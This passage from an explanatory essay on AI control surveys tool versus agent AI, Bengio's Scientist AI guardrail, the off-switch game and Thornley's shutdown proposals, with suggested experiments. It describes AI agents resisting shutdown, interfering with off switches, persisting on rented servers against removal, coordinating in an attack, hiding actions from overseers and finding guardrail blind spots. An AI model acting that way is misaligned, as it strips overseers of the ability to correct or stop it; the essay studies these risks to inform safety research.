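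Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could supervise AI in the way Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because it would work too quickly and on too large a scale. Whether people lose control depends largely on whether they could take back what they delegate. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegating to AI does not by itself disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system and institutions that can change the rules.

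### Measurements that would change the picture

Higher scores on capability tests would worry Karnofsky and Amodei but should hardly affect Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect impacts to come slowly even if capabilities advance rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even a new breakthrough is no reason to doubt their view.

Evidence that capability can quickly become power would count against the argument in "AI as Normal Technology". An example would be an agent that, in a controlled trial, kept itself running on rented computers for months while its owner and the hosting company tried to remove it. "AI as Normal Technology" also makes the testable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections.

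If defenders with similar AI systems reliably found and removed hostile copies, that should reassure those who fear a takeover. Researchers could also test whether copies would coordinate by instructing a few agents in a large group to break the rules, then counting how many of the others join in, ignore the violations or report them to a person. If most reported them promptly, Karnofsky's assumption of coordination would look much less plausible.

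Companies hold most of the missing data on self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for how much AI laboratories spend on running models to do research. They would also like to see a randomised trial of how much extra capability raises productivity. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much useful research each team finished. Gains that stayed well above 15% per point of capability would be a strong warning of runaway self-improvement, while gains of 2% or 3% would make it unlikely for the time being.

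A lasting fall in labour's share of income, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, would be a warning sign of gradual disempowerment. It would not be proof, since people could still own the AI companies or receive some of the profits through taxes. A more direct test would be for a bank or a ministry to switch off its AI systems for a day and see whether the staff could manage without them. If that became harder every year, people would be losing the ability to take control back, even if no system had ever misbehaved.

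## Can AI be useful without being an agent?

If the danger comes from systems that choose and carry out their own actions, developers could build systems that only give advice and leave any action to people. Researchers have argued about this idea since at least 2012. They disagree about how much safer such systems would be and whether anyone would keep using them once agents could do the same work.

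### Google Maps as a model

In May 2012 Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute hoped to define a goal that a superintelligent agent could safely pursue. Karnofsky thought such an agent would be more than 90% likely to cause disaster, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer option, which he called tool AI.

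Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so Karnofsky proposed that they replace the action with a clear explanation of the result, including its likely side effects. He called it a "category error" to say that such a program wants anything, as Andreessen did a decade later, but he was describing only programs that give advice without acting on it.

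An AI that only gives advice can still be dangerous. *Tools versus agents* describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and might come up with two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. Anyone would reject the first plan immediately. A commenter on Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* raised a harder case, in which people follow a long and complicated plan without understanding the reason for each step. The commenter expected most of the benefits of a very capable AI to come from plans like this.

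Suppose the agent that speeds up a shop's website were turned into a tool that only gives advice. The owner would refuse if it advised "delete the order history", but might agree if it advised "clear old records from the database". The search for the fastest website favours the deletion in both cases, and the only added safeguard is the owner's attention, which works well for short plans but less well for long ones.

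Another commenter, a system administrator, described how tools turn into agents in ordinary work without anyone setting out to build an agent. The administrator writes a program that answers a question and, once its answers are reliable, lets it act with as little human input as possible.

### Why agents may replace tools

In 2016 the writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would lead people to replace tool AIs with agents. One reason is that the faster an AI works, the more output a company loses by having a person check it. Suppose an AI system drafts a piece of work in 50 minutes and a person checks it in 10. Skipping the check shortens the job from 60 minutes to 50. If a newer system drafts the work in 5 minutes, skipping the check shortens the job from 15 minutes to 5, so a company that skips it can do three times as much work.

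Human review may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. Chess players found this out quickly because every game has a result. A ministry that relies on AI advice might take years to learn whether its officials were improving the decisions or making them worse.

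Gwern also argues that a system that can act will learn more. Suppose scientists want to find the lowest of 1,000 possible doses at which a drug works. Ten tests fixed in advance could narrow the search to about 90 doses. If an AI system chooses each test after seeing the last result, it can halve the range every time, and ten tests are enough to find the dose. An agent can also choose what data to study and how long to spend on a problem. Gwern adds that an agent can always do a tool's job by declining to act, so in principle it should never do worse than the tool.

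This is a good argument for letting a system choose what to find out, but a weaker one for giving it open-ended power to act, because a tool could recommend each of the ten tests and a technician could run them. Karnofsky had made a similar point about data, and suggested giving a tool a few safe, fixed ways to collect more.

AI companies have been moving towards agents, as Gwern predicted. The rapid growth of AI coding inside OpenAI is one sign of the pressure to do so, though OpenAI's own research doesn't show how quickly other businesses are adopting agents. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together could slow or stop the change.

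Nuclear weapons put much less pressure of this kind on their owners. A government that keeps a warhead for 30 years to deter an attack gets what it wanted if it never has to use it. Codes and two-person checks would slow down a launch, but nobody needs to launch the warhead on an ordinary day. An AI system is valuable only when it runs, so a safeguard that slows it down makes it less useful to its owner whenever it is working.

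Some people expected a race to build agents. Karnofsky replied that a programmer willing to launch an untested agent to gain power would probably also ignore any theory of safe goals, since applying it would slow the project down. He thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That is a reasonable reply to the institute he was criticising, but it implies that useful tools would not by themselves keep agents from being a danger.

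### Many services instead of one mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that work on superintelligence usually assumes a single mind pursuing its own ends, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposed thinking instead about "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a particular job.

A drug company might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict which are poisonous and a third to book laboratory time, while its scientists decide which diseases to work on. Together the services could outperform any human team. Unlike Karnofsky's tools, some could act, as the third does when it books the laboratory, but none would have a goal that outlasted its task.

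Companies train general models and run copies of them on particular tasks, rather than building a separate model for every job. Each copy is therefore limited by its instructions and scaffolding, not by what the model is able to do. These limits can fail. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents worked together even though they had separate tasks.

A defender of Drexler could answer that better barriers would have kept the tasks separate. But something still has to pass the work from one service to the next. People doing this cause the delays that Gwern described, and a company that automates it has built an agent out of services.

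### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious kind of non-agent, a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but does not act on them. One part generates theories to explain the data, and the other uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities. Researchers could use it to speed up science or to help make more advanced AI safely. It could also serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

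The proposal addresses some of Gwern's points. The proposed system's predictions could help scientists choose experiments without an agent trained to seek rewards. A software guardrail could also check an agent's actions much faster than a person could, so a company would have less to gain by removing it.

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In September 2026 it secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will help pay for computing power and more researchers, and that LawZero is opening an office in Berlin.

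The main technical progress in 2026 is a formal safety argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions meant to stop a predictor from acquiring goals.

A model trained to continue human writing may learn to imitate human drives. The proposed system would instead record that a person made a claim and separately estimate whether the claim is true. If someone writes that every AI fears being switched off, the system would try to explain why that person wrote it rather than learn to write the same thing.

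The other condition is that training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. A forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail. A system rewarded for successful forecasts after release might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues would train their system on a fixed set of data, so that the consequences of its answers could not affect its score.

Under these and other conditions, they prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

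chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, the paper takes all possible predictors before any training and groups them by how well they would score in it. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million, the same as Walske's limit for a warhead in an accident. These numbers are made up, and the paper supports its claim that R and C are small with arguments rather than measurements.

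The case for a small R is that a catastrophe would require the predictor to underestimate harm on many separate questions in a coordinated way. Independent errors would almost never do that, but errors can share a cause, as the failures at Goldsboro did. A predictor trained on too little data about a new kind of cyberattack could misjudge every step of such an attack without any hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not show whether the data would contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers.

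They also leave some of the hardest engineering for later. They specify what the labelling of the data must achieve but do not give a finished method for it. They acknowledge that a predictor might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, and their guarantee does not cover agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, and that LawZero is now working on agentic extensions. The claim about trade-offs needs experiments, which LawZero has proposed. The work on extensions suggests that LawZero's researchers want more than a predictor.

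An agent with a guardrail is still an agent, and if it searches enough plans, it will tend to find any blind spots in the guardrail. Even an honest guardrail, which would not secretly help the agent, could have them. Bengio doesn't rely on the technical solution alone. He also wants companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable AI systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

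### An off switch that a machine has reason to keep

Developers who keep building agents need them to accept correction. LeCun would write safeguards into the objective. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) explored an alternative, leaving the machine unsure what its objective is. Russell, who described the coffee robot with a reason to disable its off switch, co-wrote the paper.

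In their game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it isn't certain what that is. When considering an action, it can act at once, bypassing the off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is real, they will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot keeps its off switch because the person's decision gives it information about whether the action is good.

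People make mistakes, though. If the robot estimates a probability *p* that the action is good, and the person chooses wrongly at a rate *e* whether it is good or bad, waiting is worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 20(1 − *p*)*e*. With *p* at 60%, this is 6 − 14*e*, which reaches zero when the person is wrong three times in seven.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate above which waiting is no longer best | What the robot then does |
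|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts at once |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts at once |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% | Acts at once |

A robot that is certain of its judgement gains nothing by waiting for a person to decide, even one who never errs, and it will bypass anyone who might make a mistake. Bypassing a person can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. The danger is an overconfident robot. If an action has a 60% chance of a good result but the robot believes the chance is 99%, and the person errs 5% of the time, the robot will act without waiting. The person then loses 2 points on average, when waiting would have gained them 5.3.

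Later work has generalised the result without removing this difficulty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. A robot dealing with an imperfect person must have some uncertainty if it is to keep its off switch, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, but uncertainty isn't always enough.

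If designers made the robot as unsure as possible, it would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable to people when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. This is discouraging, because capable agents have a great many actions to choose from.

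*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related result, in which an agent that acts on what people really want can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions, because people sometimes give bad instructions. An agent that understood people very well would therefore have a reason to overrule them. An agent that wrongly believed it understood them that well would have the same reason, and its operators might not be able to tell which kind of agent they had.

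The game also assumes that the robot already wants what is best for the person. An agent that cared only about calculating digits of pi would learn nothing about pi from a person reaching for its off switch. The game explains well how a well-intentioned machine could remain correctable, but not how training would produce one. It also doesn't cover a robot with other ways to learn what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a robot might disable its off switch first, gather the information and then decide for itself.

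### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley's approach doesn't need the agent to learn anything from being switched off. Thorstad sets out Thornley's three requirements in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*: an agent should shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently.

Thornley proved that these requirements conflict for many ordinary agents. Suppose an agent runs an online bookshop and cares only about sales. It expects to sell 100 books if it works until evening and 40 if the manager shuts it down at noon. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance of shutdown, so it expects to sell 70. It could cut that chance to 10% by interfering with the button, and would then expect to sell 94. It will interfere unless doing so would lose it more than 24 sales.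 If the agent instead preferred being shut down, it would have a reason to press the button itself. Turner and colleagues counted how many goals give an agent reason to stay on, whereas Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent does once it has a preference.

One possible solution is to give the agent credit for stopping. If a shutdown at noon earned it 60 imaginary sales, both outcomes would be worth 100 and it would have no reason to interfere. But the credit has to match exactly, because with 59 the agent would gain slightly by blocking the button, and with 61 it would gain by pressing it.

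Thornley's proposal avoids this balancing act by giving the agent an incomplete ranking, like that of the travel program with no preference between Rome and Lisbon. The bookshop agent would prefer 41 sales to 40 if it stopped at noon, and 101 to 100 if it stopped in the evening. It would have no preference between stopping at noon with 40 sales and stopping in the evening with 100, even if one more sale were added to either option.

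Suppose blocking the button would take enough time to lose the agent one sale, however long it ran. The agent only compares outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Blocking would leave it with 39 sales instead of 40 if it ran until noon, and 99 instead of 100 if it ran until evening, so it leaves the button alone. The same reasoning stops it from wasting time pressing the button. It would still work hard for as long as it was running, because it prefers more sales to fewer when the running time is the same.

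The main objection is that this safety could make agents much less useful. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose "a high safety tax" on performance. For example, if the bookshop agent has no preference about how long it runs, it won't give up a sale to fix a fault that is likely to crash its server at noon. Designers could try to apply the rule only to shutdowns that people order, but the agent would then have to distinguish reliably between an order and a fault.

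The proposal also covers only part of what people want from a correctable system. In 2015 Soares and colleagues asked for agents that would also tend to repair broken safety measures. An agent with no preference about when it stops would not give up even one sale to repair a broken shutdown button, because the repair would affect only how long it ran.

Thorstad suggests that an agent could have a different kind of preference, which is to keep working when nobody objects and to stop when somebody does. He compares this to his dog, which picks up something disgusting and wants to eat it, but drops it when told to. Such a preference would explain why an agent obeys a request to stop, but not why it would let people make one. The agent might hide what it is doing so that nobody objects, just as a dog that understands "drop it" may learn to eat where nobody can see.

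*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the approaches. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, so obeying a shutdown order could outrank any number of book sales. With such a strict priority, however, the agent might stop selling books if that made it even slightly more likely to receive the order.

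### Results that would favour tools or correctable agents

Researchers could test Gwern's prediction by giving two teams the same model and the same job. One team would use the model only for advice, and the other would let it act. If the second team's lead grew with each new generation of models, advice-only tools would probably lose wherever companies compete on speed. Even if they lost in software, they might still do well in laboratory work where cells take months to grow, because taking a day to have a person check each plan would hardly matter.

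Researchers could also test Bengio's claim that a Scientist AI becomes safer with more computing power. They could train predictors of several sizes and compare their estimates of harm with what happened in simulated tasks, then train agents to get harmful plans past each predictor. If larger predictors remained hard to fool even as the agents grew more capable, that would be good evidence for the design.

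The off-switch game predicts that an agent will defer less when it thinks its overseer is unreliable. Researchers could test this by telling an agent that its overseer is wrong 5%, 20% or 40% of the time and measuring how often it waits for approval. If it waited less often as the stated error rate rose, anyone who could persuade it that its overseer was incompetent could weaken the overseer's control. If it waited equally often at every error rate, and more capable versions did the same, that would suggest a lasting habit of accepting correction.

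Researchers could test Thornley's design by giving the same long tasks to ordinary agents and to agents trained to have no preference about when they stop. Both groups would have chances to block the button or press it themselves, though either action would set their work back slightly. Thornley's agents should do neither, even in situations unlike those they met in training. Any difference in how much useful work the two groups finished would directly measure the safety tax.
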